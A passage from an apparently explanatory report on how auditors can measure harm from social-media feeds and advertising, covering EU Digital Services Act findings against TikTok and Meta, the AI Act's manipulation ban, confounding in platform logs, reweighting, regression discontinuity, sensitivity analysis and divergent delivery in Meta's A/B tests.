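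A large ratio can also describe a tiny change. If harmful posts rise from 1 to 3 per thousand, the amplification is 200 percent, but someone who sees 100 posts a day gets one extra harmful post every five days. The difference between the shares, which Morosini and colleagues use for their tests of age, gender and location, is more useful in a harm audit because it shows how much more of what users see is harmful.

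### From exposure to harm

An auditor could use the same design on the midnight app, with agents that are identical except for a declared age of 15 or 25. If the younger accounts get three more notifications after midnight each week, the auditor has measured a causal effect of declared age on notifications. Because the agents don't sleep, the audit can't measure the effect of notifications on sleep.

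To get from exposure to harm, the auditor needs a further premise about how much the extra exposure changes the harm outcome for the people who receive it. In the simplest case, each extra item has the same effect, β, on a given person. If D is the number of extra items that person receives, the average harm across users is

E[βD] = E[β] · E[D] + Cov(β, D)

The first term is the average effect of an item times the average number of extra items. The second, the covariance, is positive if the people who get the most items are also the most sensitive to them.

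Suppose a feed shows half its users 60 extra videos a month about body image and shows the other half none. Each video raises a distress score by 0.03 points for users in the first half, and would raise it by 0.01 for users in the second. Multiplying the average number of extra videos by the average effect per video gives 30 × 0.02 = 0.6 points, but the true average increase is 0.9, because the videos go to the more sensitive users. If they went to the less sensitive half instead, the true average would be 0.3. An audit that measures only average exposure and takes an average effect from a published study can therefore underestimate or overestimate the harm, depending on which users the system targets.

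The effect of one video may also depend on how many came before it. If the harm comes from repetition, a laboratory study that shows people five videos could greatly understate the effect of the five-hundredth. The comparison condition matters too, since a user who stops seeing dieting videos in one app may look for them in another.

An experiment that changes what real users see and measures their well-being afterwards would most directly support the premise. Researchers can do some of this with browser tools that alter people's feeds. Meta's internal study of people who deactivated their accounts is less suitable because it removed the whole service rather than one kind of post. Correlations between distress and exposure are weaker support because a feed that responds to viewing time will show more sad videos to people who watch them longer because they were already sad.

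TikTok may already have relevant data. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report on an internal review of a control group of about 10 percent of users. TikTok had withheld design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from this group. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His case can't show what would have happened with the changes in place. But if TikTok chose the control group at random, comparing its members' wellbeing with other users' would give the average effect of the changes.

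An auditor without such data can still work out how strong the effect would have to be to matter. For example, if the younger accounts get three more notifications a week, each extra notification would have to reduce sleep by 20 minutes for the weekly loss to reach an hour.

### The European Commission's findings

The Digital Services Act, an EU law of 2022, places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks from their design, functioning or use. These include "actual or foreseeable" negative effects on minors and serious consequences for people's physical and mental wellbeing. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks. Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) identifies Articles 28, 34 and 35 as the main provisions behind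 the Commission's first finding on addictive design. Article 28 protects minors on a wider range of platforms.

The European Commission's finding against TikTok on 6 February 2026 concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations. The Commission faulted TikTok's risk assessment and argued that users could easily dismiss its screen-time tools and that its parental controls required too much time and skill from parents. On 10 July it made similar criticisms of Instagram and Facebook, including of the time-management tools that it says Meta activates by default for teenagers.

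The Commission lists the same kinds of evidence in both cases: the company's risk assessments, its internal data and documents, its answers to questions, published research, and interviews with experts. In the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026* (2026), a spokesperson said that 7 percent of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on TikTok. Like minors' time on the app at night, this figure measures total use, not the effect of any feature.

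The finding of 6 November 2026 is closer to an exposure audit. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the European Commission objects that the feed responds to interest in subjects such as sadness or body image by showing more and more similar videos. Martin reports that investigators obtained internal documents and examined about 20,000 videos, with advice from mental health professionals and specialists in the design of such systems. They deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. Officials kept their testing methods secret so that platforms couldn't game them, and said they hadn't needed access to the exact algorithm.

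They also tested TikTok's remedies and concluded that its attempts to diversify the feed don't work, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. Simulated accounts can test these claims well because they are about how a user's action changes what TikTok shows. One official also said that long chains of similar videos harm people's mental wellbeing. That claim depends on research and expert judgement about how people respond, since counting videos can't establish it. The Commission's announcements include no estimate of the size of the effect on TikTok's users.

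The Commission may not need a measurement of harm, because a company can breach Article 34 by failing to assess a foreseeable risk properly. This rule makes sense because the company is usually the only party that could run the experiment needed to establish harm. If the law required proof of harm first, companies would benefit from not looking for it. But a finding that TikTok assessed a risk badly shouldn't be reported as a measurement of TikTok's effect on its users.

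TikTok's own 2025 assessment, which Isola (2026) examines in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, is weak. The company acknowledges that repeated viewing of permitted videos may harm wellbeing. It gives a single set of ratings to a broad category of "Online Engagement Risks", and says its safeguards reduce the risk from medium-high to medium. Its evidence includes removals of videos that break its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But these removals can't show whether the safeguard against repetition works, because that safeguard applies to videos that don't break the rules. Isola also criticises TikTok for judging its user controls by how many people adopt them. She would measure how often, and for how long, users still get harmful sequences of videos. That would be a clear improvement, though it would still measure exposure rather than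 its effects on users.

TikTok rejects both findings. It called the February finding "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. In November it said the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements, as AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026) reports.

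Julian Morgan raises a legal objection in Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026). He argues that Articles 34 and 35 are too vague for a company to have foreseen that it must turn off autoplay by default, and that the Commission should first have issued guidelines on addictive design, as Article 35 allows. He accepts that compulsive use is a real harm, but he doubts that a court would uphold the findings and sees them mainly as a way to open negotiations and show political resolve. He also thinks that a narrow focus on addiction leaves out other harms, such as discriminatory amplification.

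All three findings are preliminary. The companies can inspect the Commission's files and reply. A confirmed breach can lead to a fine of up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover. Morgan notes that the Commission took about 17 months to go from preliminary findings to a final decision against X. At that pace, decisions would come in July 2027 for TikTok's addictive design, December 2027 for Meta and April 2028 for TikTok's rabbit holes. A separate investigation into rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram was still open in November.

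### What auditors and researchers can obtain

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The platform must answer the auditor's questions and provide access to relevant data and premises. The auditor then gives an opinion (positive, positive with comments, or negative) on whether the platform has met its duties under the Act, so a positive opinion does not establish that the platform harms nobody.

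Article 40 covers access to data for regulators and researchers. The Commission and the regulator in the country where the platform is established can demand the data they need to check compliance. They can also require the platform to explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them.

Researchers who want internal data apply to a national regulator, which vets them. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. The Commission's detailed rules, Delegated Regulation 2025/2050, have applied since October 2025. They give examples of data that researchers can request, including individual users' exposure histories and the results of A/B tests, which are randomised comparisons of two versions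 of a feature.

Data access under Article 40 could be very valuable to a harm audit, because a platform may have already run a suitable experiment for commercial reasons. But the platform can ask for changes to a request if it doesn't have the data, or if access would endanger security or trade secrets. The experiment also may not have measured harm. Meta's digest test, for example, reported no measure of sleep.

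Article 40(12) separately gives qualifying researchers access to a platform's publicly accessible data. Pecher and colleagues argue that it also permits them to break TikTok's terms of service by using automated accounts to study systemic risks. The provision doesn't mention such accounts, so a platform could dispute this reading. Even ordinary access has been contentious, and by October 2025 the Commission had issued preliminary findings against four platforms over researchers' access to data, according to EU Reporter (2025).

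None of these articles expressly allows an auditor or researcher to make a platform run a new experiment on its users. The Commission's rules for annual audits, Delegated Regulation 2024/436, include experiments among the tests an auditor can use, but that is not the same as a power to change what users receive, for example by withholding notifications from half of a platform's teenagers.

The Commission has more leverage. Article 35 lists testing and adapting algorithms among the possible measures against risk, and in November the Commission said TikTok should test its algorithm regularly. Article 71 lets the Commission make a company's commitments binding, and Article 73 lets it order a company in breach to do what is needed to comply. A commitment or an order could perhaps include a randomised trial that measures harm.

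### Purpose and effect in the AI Act

The ban on manipulation in the EU's AI Act of 2024 refers directly to what a system causes people to do. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

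The ban can therefore apply even if a company never meant to distort anyone's behaviour, as long as its system has that effect. Recital 29, which explains the provision, adds that the company need not have intended the harm. Significant harm must still be at least reasonably likely, even if the company intended to distort behaviour.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, with the objective or effect of materially distorting their behaviour in a significantly harmful way. The ban doesn't require a purposefully manipulative technique. Targeting records could help show that a system picks out people in financial trouble for betting advertisements, but the regulator would also need evidence that the advertisements changed what those people did.

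A randomised experiment could provide part of that evidence. If 6 percent of people who see an advertisement place a bet, compared with 4 percent of those who don't, the advertisement must have led at least 2 percent of those who saw it to place a bet they otherwise wouldn't have. But an ordinary persuasive advertisement could have the same effect, so the regulator would still need evidence that this one impaired people's ability to decide and that the extra bets did them significant harm.

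## Effect estimates from a platform's existing data

If a platform has never run an experiment on harm, an auditor can still use its logs to compare users who received an intervention with users who didn't. This comparison can give a biased estimate of the intervention's effect because the targeting system makes the two groups different, and the better it targets, the more they differ.

Suppose a feed shows dieting videos to half its users. Half of all users already worry about their weight. Without the videos, 30 percent of the worried users would report distress about their bodies, compared with 10 percent of the others. The videos raise both rates by 2 percentage points.

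| Share of viewers who already worried | Distress among viewers | Distress among non-viewers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (random choice) | 22% | 20% | 2 points |
| 70% | 26% | 16% | 10 points |
| 90% | 30% | 12% | 18 points |
| 100% | 32% | 10% | 22 points |

The true effect is 2 points in every row. The rest of each estimate is confounding, which grows as the system gets better at finding people who will watch dieting videos.

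Comparing worried viewers only with worried non-viewers would correct the estimate in the third row but not the one in the last row. There, overlap fails because every worried user is a viewer, which leaves no worried non-viewers for comparison.

Usually the auditor has only a rough indicator of worry. If it correctly classifies 80 percent of worried users and 80 percent of the others, comparing users with the same classification lowers the estimate in the third row from 18 points to about 15. The platform chose the viewers using data such as how long each person lingers on a dieting video, which is better information than the auditor has for correcting the comparison.

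### Facebook's advertising experiments

Researchers can measure this bias when an experiment has established the true effect. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) used 15 advertising experiments run on Facebook in the US in 2015. In each, Facebook randomly divided the target audience into a test group, which could see the advertisement, and a control group, which couldn't. When the advertisement won the auction for a space in a control user's feed, Facebook showed the runner-up instead.

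The researchers then discarded the control group. They tried to recover the same effect by comparing people in the test group who saw the advertisement with those who didn't, as an advertiser without an experiment would have to.

People who see an advertisement differ from those who don't for three reasons. Heavy Facebook users see more advertisements and do more online, including shopping. The delivery system predicts who is likely to buy and raises its bids for them. Other advertisers also compete more for some users than for others. These differences usually make advertising look more effective than it is, but they can also make it look less effective. For example, a system that maximises clicks may favour people who click a lot but buy little.

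The study reports effects as lift, which is the extra purchases an advertisement causes among people who see it, as a percentage of the purchases they would have made anyway. For one retailer's campaign, the true lift was 73 percent. Comparing people who saw the advertisement with people who didn't gave an estimate of 316 percent, and matching them on age and gender gave 222 percent. The most successful method, which used all the recorded features, gave 74 percent.

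The estimates were much less accurate for other campaigns. One had a true lift of 2.4 percent, but the simple comparison gave 4,074 percent and the closest adjusted estimate was 1,306 percent. Only 6.6 percent of the test group saw this advertisement, and Gordon and colleagues suspect this left the system ample room to pick likely buyers. Another campaign also had a true lift of 2.4 percent, but nearly every method estimated a loss of 6 to 14 percent. For half of the 14 campaigns that tracked purchases, the estimates were consistently wrong by more than a factor of three.

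Fifteen experiments is a small sample, and better data or newer methods might have improved the estimates. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) repeated the exercise with 663 Facebook experiments from late 2019 and early 2020. The data had over 5,000 features, including users' interests, recent activity, past purchases from the advertiser, and Facebook's own prediction of how likely each user was to respond.

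They tried two methods. Stratified propensity score matching trains a model to predict each user's probability of seeing the advertisement and sorts users into 100 bands by that probability. Within each band, it compares people who saw the advertisement with people who didn't, then averages the differences, giving more weight to bands where more people saw it. Double machine learning adds a second model that predicts who will buy, and combines the two so that errors in one matter less if the other is accurate. Each model makes predictions only for users it wasn't trained on.

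Many experiments tracked several outcomes, which gave 1,673 comparisons in all. The table shows medians.

| Outcome | True lift | Estimated lift: double machine learning / matching | Error in points: double machine learning / matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% / 173% | 115 / 128 |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% / 176% | 103 / 152 |
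| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% / 64% | 57 / 56 |

The typical error was several times the typical true lift. For double machine learning, the error was also larger than the gap between the median estimate and the median true lift, because some estimates were too high and others too low. Estimates differed significantly from the experimental result in 75 percent of comparisons for double machine learning and 89 percent for matching.

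Both methods also produced large estimates for advertisements that had almost no effect. In one tenth of the final-step comparisons, the median true lift was 0.2 percent, but the median estimate was 29 percent with double machine learning and 38 percent with matching. An auditor using these methods could report substantial harm from a harmless feature.

Double machine learning came closer to the true effect than the unadjusted comparison did about four times out of five, but it removed at least 80 percent of the bias in only 20 to 42 percent of cases, depending on the outcome. Both methods had smaller errors for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser, but the errors were still large.

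Gordon and colleagues believe the problem lies more in the data than in the models. Facebook uses auctions to choose who sees an advertisement, and these auctions rely on information that changes constantly and that Facebook typically doesn't keep for measurement. To correct for this selection, an analyst would need logs of the features that determine whether an advertisement enters each auction, wins it, and then appears on the user's screen. Facebook probably runs billions of auctions a day, so storing these features would be very expensive, and the researchers doubt that a company could justify the cost.

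All three researchers worked for Facebook at least part-time, which gave them data that an outside auditor would rarely get. An auditor with fewer features would probably have more trouble.

### From purchases to harm

The error figures can't be applied directly to harm, because lift is measured relative to the share of people who would have the outcome anyway. If 0.5 percent of people would buy a product anyway, an error of 57 points in lift is an error of less than 0.3 percentage points in the share who buy. If 20 percent of people would be distressed anyway, the same error in lift would be an error of over 11 percentage points in the share who are distressed.

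The bias could be smaller for estimates of harm than for estimates of advertising effects, because advertising systems often select people on the same outcome the researchers measured. A feed that maximises watch time selects distressed people only to the extent that distress and watch time are correlated.

Other differences make harm harder to estimate. A platform usually has records of what people bought last month but not of how they slept or felt, so an auditor can't adjust for earlier values of the harm outcome. Nearly everyone who uses a feed also gets some recommended posts, which leaves few unexposed people for comparison, and the Facebook methods did worse when a larger share of users saw the advertisement.

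The Facebook studies are therefore a good reason to distrust a harm estimate that relies on adjusting ordinary logs, but an auditor can't use them to determine the size or even the direction of that estimate's error.

### Logs with recorded random choices

Some logs are much more useful because the platform made some choices at random and recorded the probability of each one. An auditor can then reweight users by the inverse of that probability, as in the policy-value formula. The estimated average outcome if everyone received option a is

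μ̂(a) = (1/n) Σ 1(Aᵢ = a) · Yᵢ / pᵢ(a)

Here Aᵢ is the option user i received, Yᵢ is her outcome, and pᵢ(a) is the probability that the system would give her option a. The estimated effect is μ̂(1) − μ̂(0).

Suppose the feed in the third row of the first table used a lottery that gave worried users a 90 percent chance of getting dieting videos and other users a 10 percent chance. Out of 10,000 users, 1,440 worried viewers and 60 other viewers report distress. Dividing these counts by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 1,600 and 600, which together are 22 percent of all users. Among non-viewers, 150 worried users and 450 others report distress. Dividing these counts by 0.1 and 0.9 gives 1,500 and 500, or 20 percent of all users. The difference of 2 percentage points is the true effect.

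The formula fails if the system never makes some choices. In the last row, worried users always get the videos and the others never do. The logs therefore have no worried users who didn't get the videos and no other users who did, and the formula treats both missing groups as free of distress. It gives an effect of 11 points, which is 16 percent minus 5 percent. The mistake isn't visible in the arithmetic, so an auditor has to check the probabilities first.

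Very small probabilities also make the estimates noisy. A user who had a one in 1,000 chance of getting what she got counts as 1,000 people, so any chance variation in her outcome is multiplied by 1,000 too. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Category Means Move*, simulated a recommendation system that rarely made some choices. Even with the exact probabilities, the uneven weights left 60,000 recorded views with about as much information as 3,200 equally weighted ones. Reweighting was less accurate than a cruder method that only adjusted for how much each user generally watched. With five times as many views per user, the error from reweighting fell by about half.

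Reweighting also works better for one choice than for a long series. If a feed decides 60 times a month whether to show a user a dieting video, with even odds each time, the chance that she sees none that month is 1 in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. An auditor could therefore use the logs to estimate the effect of one more dieting video, but not the effect of a month without any.

The probabilities must be the ones the system actually used in its random selection. Estimating them afterwards from recorded features, as both Facebook methods did, brings back the problem of unrecorded information.

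### Random insertions in a feed

KuaiRand, a public dataset from the Chinese video app Kuaishou, contains a simpler kind of random choice. For some requests, the app replaced one randomly chosen video in a user's list of recommendations with a random video from a pool of 7,583. Zhang and colleagues compared these insertions with the app's ordinary recommendations over 17 days in 2022, using the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos for both.

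Users watched an average of 34 percent of a video when the app recommended it normally, and 13 percent when the app inserted it at random. An analyst who had only the logs of normal recommendations would greatly overestimate how much of these videos people watch when the app inserts them at random.

The ordinary logs were better for ranking video categories than for estimating how much people watched each one. When the researchers ranked 38 categories by how much people watched, the ordinary logs and the random data gave fairly similar orders, with a correlation of 0.78. A small amount of random data also helped correct the ordinary averages. The researchers measured the gap between the two sources for each category in late April and used it to adjust the ordinary averages for early May. This reduced the average error from 0.185 to 0.025, on a scale where 1 means watching the whole video.

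Zhang and colleagues note that the app did not disclose how often it inserted videos, and that the data don't record where in the list an inserted video appeared or what it replaced. The two kinds of view may also have occurred at different times or when users were in different moods, so the gap may not be due only to choosing the right audience. The comparison covers one app and only about half of the eligible users, those who had watched at least five categories.

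For a harm audit, it would be more useful to compare people who got different inserted videos. The app drew each inserted video at random, so people who got a dieting video should differ only by chance from people who got a cooking video. An auditor could make this comparison without knowing how often the app inserted videos, but would need a measure of distress taken soon after the video. The effect of a single video is also probably too small to detect without a very large number of users.

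### Users near the decision threshold

Even a system that never chooses at random may give an auditor a fair comparison if it uses a fixed cutoff. If the midnight app notifies everyone with a score above 0.30, users at 0.301 get the notification and users at 0.299 don't, although they are otherwise almost the same. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. For a score S and a cutoff c, the effect is the jump in the average outcome at the cutoff:

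τ(c) = lim(s↓c) E[Y | S = s] − lim(s↑c) E[Y | S = s]

Suppose users sleep 2 minutes less for every 0.01 rise in their score, even without notifications, and a notification reduces their sleep by another 5 minutes. Comparing users between 0.30 and 0.40 with users between 0.20 and 0.30 gives an estimated loss of 25 minutes, because their scores differ by 0.10 on average. With bands 0.01 wide, the estimate falls to 7 minutes. Fitting a line on each side of the 0.30 cutoff and comparing the lines at the cutoff gives the correct 5 minutes.

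This requires the actual scores and cutoff, and nothing else may change at that cutoff. If users above 0.30 also get an email, the jump includes the email's effect too. Narrow bands contain few users, so the estimate can be very noisy even on a large platform.

The result applies only to users near the cutoff. The company that messaged customers with a retention score below 0.391 could have compared customers just above and just below that score. But its messages tended to drive away customers with low scores, and a comparison at 0.391 could easily have missed this.

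If a company targets by estimated effect, the users at the threshold are those for whom it considers a notification barely worth sending. A small effect on their app use is therefore expected and doesn't show that the effect on other users is small. They could lose more or less sleep than other users.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

An auditor who has only ordinary logs can still ask how much hidden confounding it would take to overturn a finding. This is called sensitivity analysis. For a hidden trait that users either have or lack, and that changes the outcome by the same amount whether or not they get the intervention, the bias is

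bias = (share with the trait among treated users − share among untreated users) × (effect of the trait on the outcome)

In the third row of the dieting example, worry is 80 points more common among viewers and raises distress by 20 points, so the bias is 0.8 × 20 = 16 points. An auditor can also use the formula in reverse. If distress is 6 points higher among viewers after every available adjustment, a hidden trait could explain the whole difference if it were 30 points more common among viewers and raised distress by 20 points.

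A common summary is the robustness value, which *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025) describes in a case from Booking.com. It is the smallest share of the remaining variation, in both the treatment and the outcome, that a hidden confounder would have to explain to bring the estimate to zero, or to make it statistically insignificant. For an ordinary linear regression, Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett give the version for an estimate of zero as

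RV = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), where f = |t|/√df

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and df is roughly the number of users. For a highly significant t of 5, the robustness value is 4.9 percent with 10,000 users but only 0.5 percent with a million. A platform's logs can therefore easily produce a highly significant estimate that a very weak confounder could explain.

A reader can also do a rougher analysis of someone else's study. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) presents a method that needs only the published estimate and its confidence interval.

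Analysts often judge whether a confounder of the required strength is plausible by comparing it with the features they have. *The Language of Approval* (2025), a study of what earns positive feedback online, reports that a hidden confounder would need an R² above 0.13 to overturn most of the effects it tested, while the strongest recorded confounder had an R² of 0.12. R² here is the share of variation a feature explains after accounting for the others. The paper describes a hidden confounder above 0.13 as unlikely.

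This reasoning can fail badly when a platform chooses who gets treated, as the 15 Facebook experiments show. Gordon and colleagues simulated a hidden feature strong enough to make each biased estimate match the experimental result, then compared it with the features they had. For the retailer with a true lift of 73 percent, stratification gave an estimate of 99 percent. A weak hidden feature, about as informative as their census data, would have accounted for the difference.

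For the campaign with a true lift of 2.4 percent, stratification estimated a lift of 1,724 percent. To account for the difference, a hidden confounder would have needed 5 to 10 times as much explanatory power as all the recorded features combined. Without the experiment, an analyst could reasonably have dismissed such a confounder as implausible and called the estimate robust, even though almost all of it was bias.

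Another approach assumes that the odds of treatment for two users with the same recorded features differ by at most a factor of Γ. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) explains that the analyst then reports the range of p-values compatible with that limit. In the dieting example, the odds of seeing the videos are 9 to 1 for a worried user and 1 to 9 for a user who isn't worried. If worry is unrecorded, the true Γ is 81, so an analyst who tried values only up to 3 would miss most of the possible bias.

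An auditor should also test findings of no harm, because confounding can hide an effect. If the logs show no difference in sleep between notified and other users, the auditor can calculate how strong a confounder would have to be to hide a 10-minute loss. By the bias formula, a trait that adds 40 minutes of sleep would be enough if it were 25 percentage points more common among notified users.

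## Randomised experiments run by platforms

A platform that decides at random who gets an intervention avoids confounding, and the largest platforms do this constantly. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 180,000 experiments of one common type that advertisers started on Meta's platforms within a three-month period. But an experiment measures only the difference between the conditions it compares, and companies usually choose those conditions to answer a commercial question.

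### What the usual tests compare

A lift test compares running an advertisement with not running it. Meta randomly chooses who is eligible to see the advertisement and shows ineligible users the runner-up instead, as in the Facebook experiments of 2015. It then compares everyone in the two groups, including people who never saw the advertisement.

An auditor could use the same comparison for harm. Suppose the advertisement reached a tenth of eligible users, and 10.2 percent of all eligible users report distress, compared with 10 percent of ineligible users. If the advertisement affected only the people who saw it, the difference of 0.2 percentage points across the whole eligible group implies an effect of 2 percentage points (0.2 / 0.1) among those who saw it. That estimate applies to the audience the delivery system chose, and another audience might react differently.

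The control group here sees the runner-up advertisement, not an empty space. If the runner-up to a betting advertisement is usually another betting advertisement, a lift test could show no harm from the first one even if betting advertisements as a whole cause a great deal of harm.

Meta already surveys people in some of its lift tests to measure what they think of a brand. A platform could ask both groups about their mood or spending in the same way.

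An A/B test compares two versions of a campaign, without a group that sees neither. Meta assigns each user to one version at random, and the results count only outcomes it can link to someone seeing an advertisement. The advertiser learns which version gets more purchases, but not how many of the buyers would have bought anyway. Likewise, if version A leaves more people distressed than version B, both may be harmful, or A may be harmless while B reduces distress.

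A platform can also remove personalisation from some users' feeds and compare those users with others who keep the normal feed. This comes closest to testing whether targeting adds to the harm, because both groups can still use the service.

| Test | Comparison | What an auditor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Lift test | An advertisement against the runner-up | Whether the advertisement harms the people it reaches, and by how much |
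| A/B test | Two versions, each with its own audience | Which version does more harm in normal use |
| Feed test | A personalised feed against an unpersonalised one | Whether personalisation adds to the harm |

To see who is harmed, the platform can make any of these comparisons separately for teenagers and adults, or for groups that differ in any other trait it recorded before the test.

### How two advertisements reach different people

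Random assignment in an A/B test determines which version of an advertisement a user can see, but not whether she sees it. Within each randomly assigned half, the delivery system tries to show that half's version to the people most likely to respond to it. The people who see version A may therefore be quite unlike those who see version B, even though the two halves are alike. Braun and Schwartz (2024) describe this problem, called divergent delivery, in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*.

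In 2018, Braun and Schwartz worked with the City of Detroit to find out which messages would attract applicants for city jobs, and found that different advertisements reached audiences with different shares of women. They tested 12 job advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, plus two for local non-profit organisations, and reached 96,150 people. Women made up 52.2 percent of those who saw the advertisements for a domestic violence officer, but 47.4 percent for a patrol officer. The gap was wider between the two non-profit advertisements. Women made up 57.0 percent of the audience for a campaign against truancy, which showed a picture of children in a classroom, compared with 50.8 percent for a police athletic league.

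These differences are fairly small, and weighting the results by gender could correct for them if the audiences differed only in gender. But the delivery system relies mostly on information that Facebook doesn't report to advertisers. Two audiences with the same mix of genders and ages can still differ in what they read, buy and worry about.

Divergent delivery can make the weaker advertisement look stronger. Braun and Schwartz imagine two advertisements, one built on words and the other on numbers, shown to an audience of "poets" and "quants". Lift here is the increase in the response rate, in percentage points.

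| | Words advertisement | Numbers advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Lift among poets | 12 | 8 |
| Lift among quants | 31 | 29 |
| Quants as a share of the people reached | 42% | 74% |
| Average lift among the people reached | 20 | 24 |

The words advertisement works better on both poets and quants. But the numbers advertisement goes mostly to quants, who respond more to either advertisement, so its average is higher. If quants made up 57 percent of both audiences, the averages would be 23 for words and 20 for numbers. An advertiser sees only the original averages, so it can't tell that the words advertisement works better.

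Braun and Schwartz measure the divergence with an odds ratio:

ρ = (odds that a person reached by A is a poet) / (odds that a person reached by B is a poet)

A value of 1 means that both advertisements reach the same mix. In the example, ρ is (58/42) / (26/74), or about 3.9.

The same reversal could mislead an auditor. Suppose a betting advertisement that offers a free bet causes 3 percent of problem gamblers and 0.2 percent of other people to overspend, while a plain advertisement causes 2 percent and 0.1 percent to do so. The free-bet advertisement is more harmful to both groups. But if problem gamblers make up 10 percent of its audience and 40 percent of the plain advertisement's audience, it will cause 0.48 percent of its viewers to overspend, compared with 0.86 percent for the plain one.

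Adding a no-advertisement group for each version, as the Detroit experiment did, gives a correct lift for each version's own audience, but the comparison between versions is still flawed because the audiences differ. An early alternative, showing the control group a public service announcement, has the same weakness because the platform targets the announcement too.

The effect of divergent delivery on the comparison depends on how differently people respond. In simulations by Braun and Schwartz, it made no difference when poets and quants responded alike. They also think testing can make reversals more likely, because a test forces the delivery system to keep showing an advertisement that does badly with everyone, which it might drop in an ordinary campaign. The system then shows that advertisement to the people most likely to respond.

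For an advertiser who only wants to know which version will do better on the same platform, divergent delivery is part of what the test should measure. An auditor may want to include it too. Because eligibility is random, comparing everyone assigned to version A with everyone assigned to version B validly estimates how much more harm one version does than the other, including harm from whom it reaches. But the difference cannot be attributed to the content alone.

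### Balance in Meta's own tests

Outsiders can check an A/B test for divergent delivery only by age and gender. Burtch and colleagues, most of them Meta employees, were also able to compare audiences on 14 ordinary features, such as age group, language and number of friends, and on a user embedding, a list of 72 numbers that Meta's models use to represent a person. The embedding draws on things like the pages a person has liked and how often they click on advertisements, so it is much closer to the information that guides delivery.

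For each feature they calculated a standardised difference:

d = (average in one group − average in the other) / standard deviation

A common rule of thumb is that a difference of more than 0.2 in either direction is meaningful. The researchers also tested whether each difference was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. If the groups differ only by chance, about 5 percent of these tests should give a significant result.

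| Tests | Significant differences | Differences beyond 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,204 lift tests | 5% | 0.16% |
| 181,890 A/B tests | 25% | 22% |
| A/B tests with matching settings, aimed at purchases and similar outcomes | 32% | 14.4% |
| 612 A/B tests with matching settings, aimed at awareness | 18% | 5.07% |
| 3 A/B tests with the strictest settings | about 5% | none |

The lift tests gave the results expected of a randomised experiment, but the A/B tests did not, partly because advertisers often gave the two versions different budgets, audiences or goals. Matching these settings helped, as did choosing awareness as the goal, because Meta then tries to reach as many people as possible rather than those most likely to buy.

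The three tests in the last row also used a single still image for each version and showed it about once per person. Few advertisers do all this. Burtch and colleagues searched two more years of data and found only 17 further tests that did. About 5 percent of the differences in those 17 tests were significant, although around 3 percent of the differences in embeddings were larger than 0.2. They also checked one purpose-built test of five advertisements, which were manually restricted to the Facebook news feed, and found no imbalance.

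This evidence is encouraging but thin, and Burtch and colleagues don't claim that the settings eliminate divergent delivery. For advertisers who can see only age and gender, they suggest treating any difference in either of more than 1.5 standard errors as a warning sign, because imbalance in the hidden features began to appear above that level in the 612 awareness tests. Smaller differences don't guarantee that the hidden features are balanced.

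These settings make the comparison of content fairer by giving the delivery system less freedom to choose who sees an advertisement and how often, but those choices are what a harm audit is meant to examine. A betting advertisement shown once each to as many people as possible may do little harm, even if the same advertisement in an ordinary campaign could reach mainly problem gamblers, many times over.

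### Separating the content from the delivery

Adjusting for the audience after the test, for example by comparing only women who saw version A with women who saw version B, can still leave differences between the two groups. Suppose two advertisements have no effect on mood and are shown only to young women. One is about dieting, and 60 percent of its viewers already worry about their weight. The other is about travel, and 20 percent of its viewers do. If 30 percent of worried women and 10 percent of other women feel distressed whichever advertisement they see, the rates among viewers are 22 percent and 14 percent. Adjusting for age and gender does not reduce this 8-point difference, because all the viewers are young women.

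Pal and Susarla (2026) give the general reason in *Algorithm or Creative?*. An analyst who adjusts with a regression fits something like this:

outcome = α + β × (version) + γ × (audience) + error

Random assignment makes the version a user could see independent of the error term, which contains all her unrecorded traits. But the version partly determines the audience. When the analyst holds the audience fixed, she compares people whom the delivery system selected for different reasons, so the version and the error term become related again. This biases the adjusted estimate, β, even though the platform assigned versions at random. Adjustment of Facebook's ordinary logs failed because of the same hidden differences between users.

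Pal and Susarla instead propose changing the experiment by adding a third group, or arm. In a live campaign on Meta, they tested the effect of a phrase aimed at women. In one arm, the phrase appeared only in the advertisement's metadata, which the delivery system uses but people don't see.

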